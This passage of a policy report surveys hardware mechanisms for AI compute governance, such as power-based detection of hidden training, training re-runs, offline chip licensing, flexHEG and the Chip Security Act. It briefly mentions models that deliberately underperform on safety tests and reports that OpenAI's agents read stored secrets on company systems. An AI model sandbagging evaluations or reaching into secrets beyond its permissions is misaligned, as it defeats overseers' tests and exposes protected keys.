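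An inspector has to know which chips worked together and what they were doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers could otherwise report only some of the chips in a run. Software for managing clusters already shows how the chips are connected, but the operator may be able to tamper with it. A network switch has information only about its immediate neighbours. One possible answer is for each chip to encrypt what it sends and exchange keys only with chips that have proved their identity, so that the keys also record which chips were connected. But training can run on separate groups of chips that only occasionally exchange averaged corrections, so a few compromised devices could secretly join two groups that were supposed to be separate.

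### Recognising training by its power use

Each training step includes a backward pass and a weight update, which inference lacks, so training produces a repeating pattern in the chip's power and memory use. The cloud classifiers described in the previous section look for such patterns. Four studies from 2026 tested similar detectors against disguised training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to detect disguised training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises, retrained the classifier on them and tried again. In the last round, the attacker could study the previous classifier's inner workings.

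Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip so they didn't have to trust the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, then added 680 recordings of disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but built the detector from examples of permitted work, with no examples of training. The detector flagged anything that didn't resemble the permitted work.

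Clamping a probe to every chip in a large cluster would be laborious. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter for a whole data centre would be enough. In a large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at that pace. A meter taking two readings a second is fast enough to show this pattern.

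| Study | Signal | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own sensors | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected | Operator can't falsify the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule | Access to each chip |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | At least 99.9% of windows detected | At least 99.9% detected | Clean recordings of permitted work |
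| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% over a day | Real sites behaving like the simulation |

The hardest disguise to detect in the first two studies mixed a lot of inference with low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. This matters more for enforcing rules about modified models than for detecting a 10^26 FLOP run, because developers don't normally use low-rank adaptation to train a large new model from scratch. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. At 69 per cent, a developer would need more than three times as many chips to finish on time.

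In the data-centre simulation, the best way to hide a training run was to vary the amount of work in each step. This didn't slow the chips, but the model learned less from each operation. In small experiments, reaching the same loss took 93 to 267 per cent more compute. If that held at full scale, hiding a $31 million run would cost an extra $29 million to $83 million.

The accuracy figures understate the problem of false alarms. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, a cluster of 32,000 chips would produce about 87,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but inspectors would clearly have to look for many chips raising alarms together, which a large training run should cause.

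Kimpson's method can also fail without anyone noticing. One set of recordings was supposed to show only permitted work. When about 5 per cent of it was training, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely. It still flagged ordinary training, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test. Inspectors would need to supervise those recordings closely. The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters, and the operator didn't adapt to the detector.

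### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

An inspector can't reliably work out a cluster's total computation from its electricity use, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator could run the declared work unusually efficiently and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on A100 chips to calculate the largest amount of hidden work that a perfect power meter couldn't rule out. In the worst case, this was 116 per cent of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster format. It is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a schedule that could hide at least 41 per cent.

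The limit fell to 5.9 per cent when the operator faced several further restrictions and an inspector could re-run the declared work. But 32,000 chips running at a full speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 5.9 per cent of that is 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. A power meter is therefore much better at detecting training than at measuring how much is done.

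### Recording what goes in and out

Inspectors could also record the data that chips exchange. Taps on the links inside a cluster would capture the training itself, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists two unsolved problems: building suitable taps, and proving from the recorded traffic that the cluster ran only the declared work.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to tap only the links between the data centre and the outside world. A device would hash everything that passed through and send the hashes to the inspector, while the operator kept the data. Later the inspector could pick some hashes at random and require the operator to bring the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work produced that data. If 0.1 per cent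 of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

This would make it hard to get a model trained in a hidden run out of the building, or to sell its answers, without leaving a record, but it wouldn't stop the run itself. It assumes that someone guards the site well enough to keep people from running a secret cable or carrying out a disk. Cankaya and colleagues haven't built the device, though they expect a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

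### Shavit's snapshots

Shavit's 2023 scheme combines signed records with re-running. Each chip in a large run holds a piece of the model's weights. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the firmware would pause the chip, copy that piece to the owner's storage, and keep a hash of the copy where the owner couldn't change it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in other weights.

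The developer would also keep a transcript of each run, containing its settings, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints of the whole model. When an inspector found a hash of model weights on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that led to exactly those weights. A piece of a model contains millions of numbers, so it should be very hard to invent a different training history that ends with the same numbers. The inspector could then read the run's true compute from the transcript.

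The inspector doesn't have to visit every chip. If a hidden run used a share f of the owner's chips and the inspector examines s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one chip from the run is

1 − (1 − f)^s

With f = 5 per cent and s = 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. For a given f, the result does not depend on how many chips the owner has, so 60 inspections work as well for a company with 640,000 chips as for one with 64,000.

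The company in the previous section had 500,000 chips and could hide a 10^26 FLOP run on 32,000 of them, or 6.4 per cent. Inspecting 46 chips at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. For a 10^25 FLOP run on 3,200 chips, the same chance would require 467 inspections.

The formula assumes that the inspector has a complete list of the company's chips and that every chip in the run has kept a snapshot. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in 30 days and is almost certain to save one in 90. A snapshot from early in the run doesn't show that the run later crossed the threshold, so Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs that reach at least twice the threshold.

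The worst gap in Shavit's scheme is that it had no reliable way to tell whether a chip's memory held a model at all. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, so some would have to be exempt, and a developer could use those for a hidden training run. The scheme came before most of the tests above, and sensors that recognise training might help close this gap.

### Re-running parts of the training

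A transcript is useful only if somebody can check it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector would pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training between them. By the same sampling formula, if a developer has falsified 5 per cent of the segments, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of catching it, however many segments the run contains.

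Repeating a fixed number of segments takes less compute when the segments are shorter. If a run of 10^26 FLOP has 1,000 segments, repeating 60 of them takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. With 10,000 segments, it takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which about 190 chips could do in 90 days. But the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 10,000 checkpoints would fill about 8 petabytes, not counting the extra data needed to restart training.

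Honest re-runs don't always match, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips that divide up the work differently add in different orders, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that these small differences can build up over a run until the final weights differ. An inspector could accept results that are close enough, but a developer could then hide small changes within the tolerance.

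Software can remove the problem by fixing the order of every sum. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues did this in *OPEN-1B* (2026) for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact matches for all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fixing the order slows the computation somewhat, and neither paper tested a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 250 times the size of OPEN-1B. Still, these results weaken the old objection that training can never be repeated exactly.

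Deliberate forgery is harder to rule out. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of this kind of check with false transcripts, and Shavit knew of no provably secure method. A developer might also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Requiring developers to start every new model from random weights generated by a known formula would expose this.

Another defence is to have developers commit to their data and settings before the run by giving the inspector a hash of them. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, because much of the training data is generated during the run.

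Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared training took place. It cannot rule out a second run on other chips, so Baker and colleagues treat checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work as separate tasks.

### What a developer can prove without showing the model

Developers won't want to hand over weights that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, or the data and methods behind them. Hashes solve part of this problem. A developer can give the inspector the hash of a transcript on the first day and reveal the transcript only if the inspector later asks to check it. The hash reveals almost nothing about the transcript, but the developer can't change the transcript afterwards without changing the hash.

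Shavit proposes running the check on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the transcript, the cluster repeats the chosen segments, and the inspector learns only whether the results match the transcript. The cluster could also run a safety evaluation and report the score, which would also prove that the tested model came from the declared run. Both sides would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the machines.

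In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted cluster. It proves mathematically that a statement is true, such as "this run took less than 10^25 FLOP", without revealing anything else. In 2023 Shavit judged such methods far too slow for the largest models.

Sensors can also expose secrets. Researchers have used power and magnetic signals to reconstruct a model's structure and even some of its weights. Inspectors can reduce this risk by recording less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well when they kept only one in 256 measurements.

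Secrecy is easier to manage under a domestic law than between rival states. The European Commission can already demand documents from a developer, and Illinois will let auditors see unredacted ones. A national regulator could read a transcript under ordinary confidentiality rules, without waiting for better cryptography, though it would have to protect it from theft.

### How close the methods are to use

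In April 2026, Ansari rated workload classification as usable now if the operator cooperates, and as needing a few more years of engineering if the operator doesn't. Ansari also rated attestation built on existing chip features as a near-term prospect, but judged that on-chip metering, proofs of training, and attestation that could withstand a hostile government all still needed research.

Some of these ratings look slightly pessimistic now, because they predate the tests of disguised training and the exact re-runs. But those tests used single chips, small groups of chips, small models or simulations. *Beyond Training* found a similar pattern in September for methods that monitor finished models. Fifteen of the 20 methods it rated were based on commercial technology, but none was adequate against a state-level operator.

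Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitoring known chips. They expect it to keep working even if thresholds fall, because inspectors watch each chip individually. But their confidence rests partly on being able to cut the power to the whole site as a last resort if doubts remain. A regulator enforcing a testing law could hardly shut down a data centre that serves millions of customers because a sensor gave an unclear reading. It would need only enough evidence to justify demanding the developer's records, which a power meter and a few dozen random inspections might provide.

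## Chips that need a licence to train

A regulator could use the sensors and signed records in the previous section to detect that a developer had skipped a test, but the training would continue until somebody intervened. Hardware gating would make the chips themselves stop. Each chip would work at full speed only while it held a valid licence, a small file signed by the regulator, and a developer that skipped a required test wouldn't get its next licence.

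Six of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some form of gating. Five would limit the links between chips, four include off switches, and three use licences in the chip's firmware.

### How offline licensing works

Offline licensing doesn't need a constant network connection. The owner can carry requests and licences in and out of a sealed data centre, or exchange them with the regulator by email. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update.

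1. **Request.** The owner sends the regulator the chip's ID, perhaps with its location and planned use.
2. **Signing.** The regulator writes a licence containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. It signs the file with a secret key.
3. **Checking.** The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is in its firmware. It also checks that the ID is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used.
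4. **Counting.** The chip records the licence number in protected memory, starts work and subtracts each clock cycle from the allowance.
5. **Stopping.** When the allowance reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.
6. **Renewal.** The owner applies again, and the regulator can refuse if the owner has broken the rules or an inspector has found chips missing.

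Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight days.

A regulator could add an expiry date to each licence, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't set back. Counting cycles instead avoids the need for such a clock, but an owner can save unused licences and keep training after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes requiring a signed report from the chip, before each renewal, that it has used its earlier licences.

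Protected memory is also scarce. Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits that can be written once and never erased. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life would need each licence to cover about 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could put a new random number in each request and accept only a licence that matched it. It would then need no record of old licences, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

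### What happens when the allowance ends

Ansari describes a scheme from the think tank RAND in which a chip without a licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. RAND compared the scheme with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of a processor after the customer pays.

If unlicensed chips fell back to 1 per cent of full speed, a 90-day training run would take about 25 years on the same chips. That fallback speed may still be too high for a company with a very large number of chips. For example, 500,000 unlicensed chips would be equivalent to 5,000 at full speed, which could in theory reach 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days.

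Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated finer control of Nvidia's A100 chip. Reducing the chip's shared cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by up to 80 per cent but barely affected answer generation. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond roughly reversed this pattern. The controls needed negligible extra circuitry.

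The tests covered inference, so the figures may not carry over to training. Slowing a chip also does not reduce the total compute a run uses. If speed is cut by 80 per cent, a 90-day run takes 450 days and still crosses the threshold. Throttling would give officials more time to investigate.

The bigger limitation is that a licence lets a chip run any workload. A company that serves customers from 500,000 licensed chips could move 32,000 of them to an undeclared training run without new licences, so offline licensing can't enforce a testing threshold by itself. If a regulator discovers a violation some other way, it can refuse to renew the company's licences. That is a strong penalty, but refusing to renew all of them would also cut off the company's customers.

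### Limits on links between chips

Large training runs need fast connections between chips, so a rule could target those connections instead. Chips would work freely in small groups, but the owner would need permission to join them into a large cluster.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. With a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, within which they exchange data quickly, but they exchange data only slowly with anything outside. This is simple, but it makes broken chips hard to replace. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it exchanges data with and blocks connections to more than a set number of them. A regulator can raise the cap after the developer passes a test, so this version suits a testing law better.

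A limit on traffic leaving a pod has to apply to the pod as a whole. Ansari reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on limiting each chip's traffic outside its pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. At about that rate per chip, a pod of 256 chips could send a full set of corrections for a 405-billion-parameter model, 810 gigabytes, in about three seconds. If the whole pod shared 1 gigabyte per second, sending them would take 13.5 minutes.

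Even a 13.5-minute exchange may not prevent a large run. If each training step takes five seconds and the pods combine their results only every 500 steps, they compute for about 42 minutes between exchanges. The exchange would then add at most a third to the training time, though the developer might also lose some efficiency by combining results less often. Ansari rates link limits on the chip itself as speculative, partly because of this kind of training, though limits on outside network equipment could come sooner. O'Gara and colleagues expect this kind of training to weaken licences less, because every chip needs its own licence wherever it is.

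### Off switches built into the chip

An owner who controls the network can block a command to stop, so a remote off switch can't depend on one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. This works like offline licensing but would be built into the chip's circuits instead of its firmware.

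The design uses the thousands of small security circuits described earlier, which Petrie calls security blocks. Each controls an essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. A block sends a request for permission containing a fresh random number, checks the signed reply, and works until its allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

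The blocks store only a public key, so an attacker who read it could not use it to forge a licence. Petrie suggests mixing several block designs in case one kind of cryptography fails. But manufacturers would have to build the blocks into new chips, and the switch could not distinguish training from other work.

### flexHEG

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let a regulator set rules about the training run itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it and can inspect, encrypt or block data. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both chips. If sensors detect a break-in, the device wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

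Possible rules include a limit on a model's total training compute, a licence for runs above a threshold, and a test the model must take before training can continue. A set number of authorised bodies have to sign new firmware to change the rules. The processor could require an update every three months, for example, and block the chip if none arrived.

A rule about total compute needs more than a meter on each chip, because the meters don't show which operations went into which model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that every chip keep a log with a separate entry for each chip that contributed to its data. When a chip sends data, it sends its log too, and the receiving chip keeps the higher of the two logs' figures for each entry.

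Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed on only a running total, A would add the 3,000 it received from B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, the log would list 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

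A developer could try to reset the compute count by exporting a partly trained model and re-importing it as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor check large imports, or that the system delay them for several months. With a three-month delay and a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, reaching 10^27 would take ten stages and more than two years of waiting. The delay would also affect honest developers who wanted to add new data, so they would need the auditor to check their imports.

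Enforcement is optional, since a company could use the same hardware only to prove what it had done. It could also bind its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and show others that it couldn't cancel the commitment.

| Design | What it can enforce | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | Only approved owners can use their chips | Can't tell training from other work | Petrie's 2024 estimate was within a year |
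| Limits on links | No large cluster without permission | Training that needs little communication | Speculative on the chip, according to Ansari |
| Built-in off switches | Same as licensing, but harder to defeat | Same as licensing, and needs new chips | Needs research, according to Ansari |
| flexHEG | Rules on a run's compute, tests and use of weights | Complex, and can't judge a test's quality | Needs research, according to Ansari |

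### Years of work and the first prototypes

The firmware version would be quickest to build. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features already. A licence check is also simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip doesn't need to detect what kind of work it is doing.

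New hardware takes much longer. Ansari cites CNAS's estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If leading firms started now, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to displace the old ones at the frontier. On those figures, the newer chips would take over between 2030 and 2034, well after the 2027 deployment they wanted.

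Both estimates concern the most advanced training. About 3,200 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, however old they are, so chips without the controls could still reach a fixed threshold long after leading developers had replaced them.

Petrie and Aarne suggest shortening the wait by putting the guarantee processor in a network card, which a data centre can replace without changing the AI chip. Amazon already fits its own network cards to some Nvidia systems. The enclosure is a harder problem because, although IBM and Private Machines sell small security processors with the highest US government rating for physical protection, AI chips give off far more heat and need frequent repairs.

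The added cost is unknown. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a 1 to 2 per cent increase normally, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with strong support from senior leaders. On a $31 million training run, 5 per cent would be about $1.5 million.

Early prototypes test parts of the idea. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) reported work on an open-source proof of concept costing less than $5,000 a unit, which wasn't meant to meet all of the paper's security requirements. A memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. By April 2025, there was a prototype that took detailed power measurements.

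*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) reports the most complete test of a gate, on a small programmable chip running a language model. A separate authority signs and encrypts each job, and the gate checks the whole job before passing on any part of it. In hardware tests, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

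Each job in this system is a single matrix multiplication, and one pass through the model takes 210 of them, so approving a training run is a very different problem. El-Hadedy also excludes physical attacks and assumes that untrusted software can't reset the gate. The experiment is useful evidence for licensing because it shows that fast, one-time approval can work in hardware, but it doesn't show whether a determined owner could remove the approval requirement.

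The protected mode on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypts the fast links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia built this to protect customers' data, but it fills one gap for link limits and flexHEG, which need the same kind of encryption.

### One run, from declaration to renewal

Suppose a law requires a developer to pass a test halfway through any run of 10^26 FLOP. No government has such a scheme, so the details are illustrative. The developer plans to use 32,000 chips for 90 days. It sends the regulator its compute estimate, the chips' IDs and a plan to test the model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which it expects to reach on day 45. The regulator signs a licence for each chip that allows enough clock cycles for 50 days.

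On day 45, the developer saves a checkpoint and calculates the hash of its weights. An outside tester confirms the hash and runs the tests, and the model passes. The tester signs a certificate containing the hash, the tests, the results and the date. The regulator checks the certificate and signs new licences for another 50 days. Each chip checks its own licence and keeps working.

If the test isn't finished by day 50, the cluster stops. The run costs $31 million, so each idle day wastes about $340,000 of computing, which puts pressure on the tester to hurry. A longer first licence would reduce that pressure but let the developer train further before anyone knew the test result.

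With ordinary offline licensing, the chips do not receive the certificate. They can verify that the regulator signed the licence and that it is new and meant for them, but only the regulator can link the licence to the test. The developer could therefore resume from a different checkpoint or train another model, and the chips would still accept the licence.

The licence doesn't fix the amount of training exactly. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed, 50 days allow about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 60 per cent, the same number of clock cycles allows 8.3 × 10^25. A regulator that needed a firm limit would have to issue smaller allowances or meter the operations directly.

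flexHEG could make the link stronger. Before training resumed, the guarantee processors could hash the weights in the chips' memory and compare the result with the certificate. The match would last only until the next training step changed the weights, so the processors would also need records showing that the later weights came from the tested ones. They could even run an automatic test themselves and refuse to continue if the model scored above a danger level.

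Gating can make a developer take a test, but no chip can verify that the test was good, so the quality of the result still depends on the tester. The signature on a certificate is equally valid whether the test was badly chosen or excellent. A model that deliberately underperforms on the test would also get its licence, and Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust against models trained to do this a very difficult open problem.

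### Why release is harder to gate

A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips for months, but running the finished model takes very few. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so they fit on an ordinary disk and in the memory of about a dozen 80-gigabyte chips. Anyone who copies the weights to chips without the licence control can run the model, and later refusing to renew a licence will not affect those chips.

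To control release, the system therefore has to keep the weights from leaving in usable form. Petrie and colleagues propose that flexHEG devices encrypt the weights so that only other approved devices can decrypt them. Those devices could then run the model only with particular safeguards. A regulator could approve a release by letting the training cluster send the weights to the devices that serve customers.

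*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that current hardware can protect weights without special governance chips, though full chip-level control isn't yet available for most hardware. This protection is useful against theft, which both the developer and the regulator want to prevent. Enforcing a release rule against the developer is harder, because the developer may have had an unencrypted copy of the weights at some point, and a single copy is enough to release them.

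Encryption also can't control what people do with the model's answers. Customers can train another model on them, or combine several approved models into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that further training or merging outside the system would add more capability than a tenfold increase in compute. They suggest setting the limits low enough to allow for such gains.

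A regulator could refuse to let the weights of an open-weight model leave the protected system. Once it approved the release, it could not reverse the decision or restrict the model's use, because people could run the model on their own chips.

### Tampering and stolen keys

Physical attacks on the gate range from disturbing the chip's power supply at a critical moment to altering its circuits. Some need expensive equipment and skilled staff, so it matters whether an attacker can repeat them across thousands of chips. Petrie's off switch is meant to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, so it would still meet its goal if an attacker unlocked a smaller number.

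The protection a chip needs depends on who might cheat. CNAS distinguishes owners who would make little effort to cheat, those who would spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, and those who don't mind being discovered. A company under a domestic testing law is unlikely to belong to the last group, because the government can fine it or search its premises. For such a company, seals that show tampering, cameras and surprise inspections may be enough. Between hostile states, the chip may need to disable itself before an attacker succeeds.

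Stealing the regulator's signing key would be much more efficient than attacking chips, since the thief could issue unlimited licences. The manufacturer's firmware key is just as sensitive, because a thief could use it to make altered firmware look genuine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read stored secrets on the company's own systems, so an ordinary networked server looks like a poor place for either key. Petrie recommends dedicated security hardware, strict physical access, and separate keys for different batches of chips.

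Several bodies could also share the power to sign licences. Suppose five each hold a key and a licence needs signatures from any three of them. If a thief has a 2 per cent chance of getting any particular key in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single key. The holders would need different software and staff, since a shared weakness could expose all five keys at once.

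Attackers could also hide a flaw in the design or insert one at the factory. The flexHEG paper calls for the guarantee processor's design to be open, so outsiders can compare it with chips from the production line. A design that depends on secrecy would be a bad basis for a rule that competing companies have to trust.

### Outages and wrongful blocking

Chips that stop when a licence doesn't arrive can also stop by accident, for example if the office that issues licences loses its network, signing keys or staff. Such a stoppage could disrupt hospitals and banks that rely on AI services.

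Early renewal prevents most of this. If licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are spread evenly, a ten-day outage stops a third of the chips, or none if every owner renews ten days early. Petrie also suggests keeping backup keys in several places and, in an emergency, sending licences by satellite or on a storage device.

But with longer licences, a regulator takes longer to stop a training run. If a developer's licences had 30 days left when the regulator decided to stop a 90-day run, the developer could still complete a third of the run before they expired. In an emergency, a government would do better to order the operator to cut the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI chips apart from other important computers so that the power can be cut without shutting those computers down.

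Hardware faults are harder to plan for. If a chip had 10,000 security blocks and each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, about 1 per cent of chips would fail each year, or 320 in a cluster of 32,000. If each chip's enclosure raised a false alarm once a century on average, the cluster would also have about 320 false alarms a year. Destroying a chip at each alarm would be hard to justify on cost, so in a domestic scheme an alarm should pause the chip and trigger an inspection instead.

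Officials can also block a chip wrongly, through a clerical error or by taking too long. Because the licence expires, a delay in renewing it has the same effect as a refusal, as with the approval rules for release described earlier. A law could instead require the signing office to renew licences automatically unless an official gave written reasons to stop, and could allow a quick appeal to a court.

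The rule could also be narrower. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips keep a baseline set of permissions after a licence expires, such as working in small clusters or running particular approved models. Most chips that serve customers might then never need a licence, and a dispute about training wouldn't interrupt their work. But these permissions would be hard to withdraw if someone later found that an approved model was dangerous.

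### Surveillance and abuse by the issuer

Offline licensing can reveal very little to the regulator, who needs only the chip's ID and a request. The chip doesn't have to report what it computed. The 2024 flexHEG report said that chips would never send information without the owner's permission and review. Each chip would check a rule locally and give the owner a short signed statement to pass on.

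In practice, a regulator would need information about a developer's training to decide whether to renew its licence. The later flexHEG report also accepts that early versions would need physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns each chip and where it is. This information would already exist under some of the schemes described earlier, but officials could use the licence to force owners to provide it.

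The most serious objection is that officials could refuse a company a licence because of its politics, demand concessions in return for approval, or favour a competitor. This worry became more concrete in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models. Anthropic carried out the order itself and could at least have challenged it first. If its chips had needed government licences, officials could have stopped them by not issuing the licences.

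Petrie suggests that chip manufacturers shouldn't decide on licences either, because they might approve customers to avoid bad publicity. Requiring several independent bodies to sign would make abuse harder. If a licence needs three of five signatures, one hostile official can't block it, though three can. A public record of every refusal and its reasons would help courts and journalists notice a pattern.

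A general rule that every training run above the threshold needs a certificate from an approved tester would give officials much less room to single out one company than case-by-case licences for any use of a chip. Officials would still choose the testers and decide what counts as a pass, so the law would have to constrain those choices too.

Another risk of updatable rules is that officials could introduce flexHEG to enforce one narrow test and later use a compulsory update to add reporting duties or ban other kinds of work. The original idea was to build permanent limits on future updates into the hardware, but Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably not feasible, at least in early versions, because nobody can yet define every forbidden change precisely enough for a chip to detect it. They consider hardware that only verifies claims and has no forced updates the safest option,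 though a regulator could not use such hardware to block training.

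## Putting the controls into use, at home and between states

The Chip Security Act, the hardware rule closest to becoming American law, is far more modest than flexHEG or offline licensing. It would require companies to show that AI chips sold abroad hadn't ended up in a forbidden country, but not to measure training or test models for safety. A developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP on chips that passed every check, and the Act wouldn't require anyone to report it.

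The Act could still help a later testing rule. Officials would gain experience with lists of chip owners and possibly with signed reports from chips, and they would learn how hard some owners try to cheat.

### A rule against smuggling

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smuggling was happening. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Those chips probably belong to many different buyers, but if one organisation had all 140,000 and each was about as fast as an H100, it could carry out four 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

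The Chip Security Act is part of the annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) names the Act as one of three chip measures in the text. Congress hadn't passed the bill by 9 December, when it was due to go to the House Rules Committee before final votes in both chambers. The House passed an earlier version 216–212 in July, as Lee (2026) describes in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

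Passage looks likely, since Congress passes a defence bill almost every year. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee also backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### What the Act would require

The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. The December text may differ. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened one of the other chip measures.

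The amendment would require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered chip, and it lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal, or from another organisation the Commerce Department considers reliable
- a location check in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server
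- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden country

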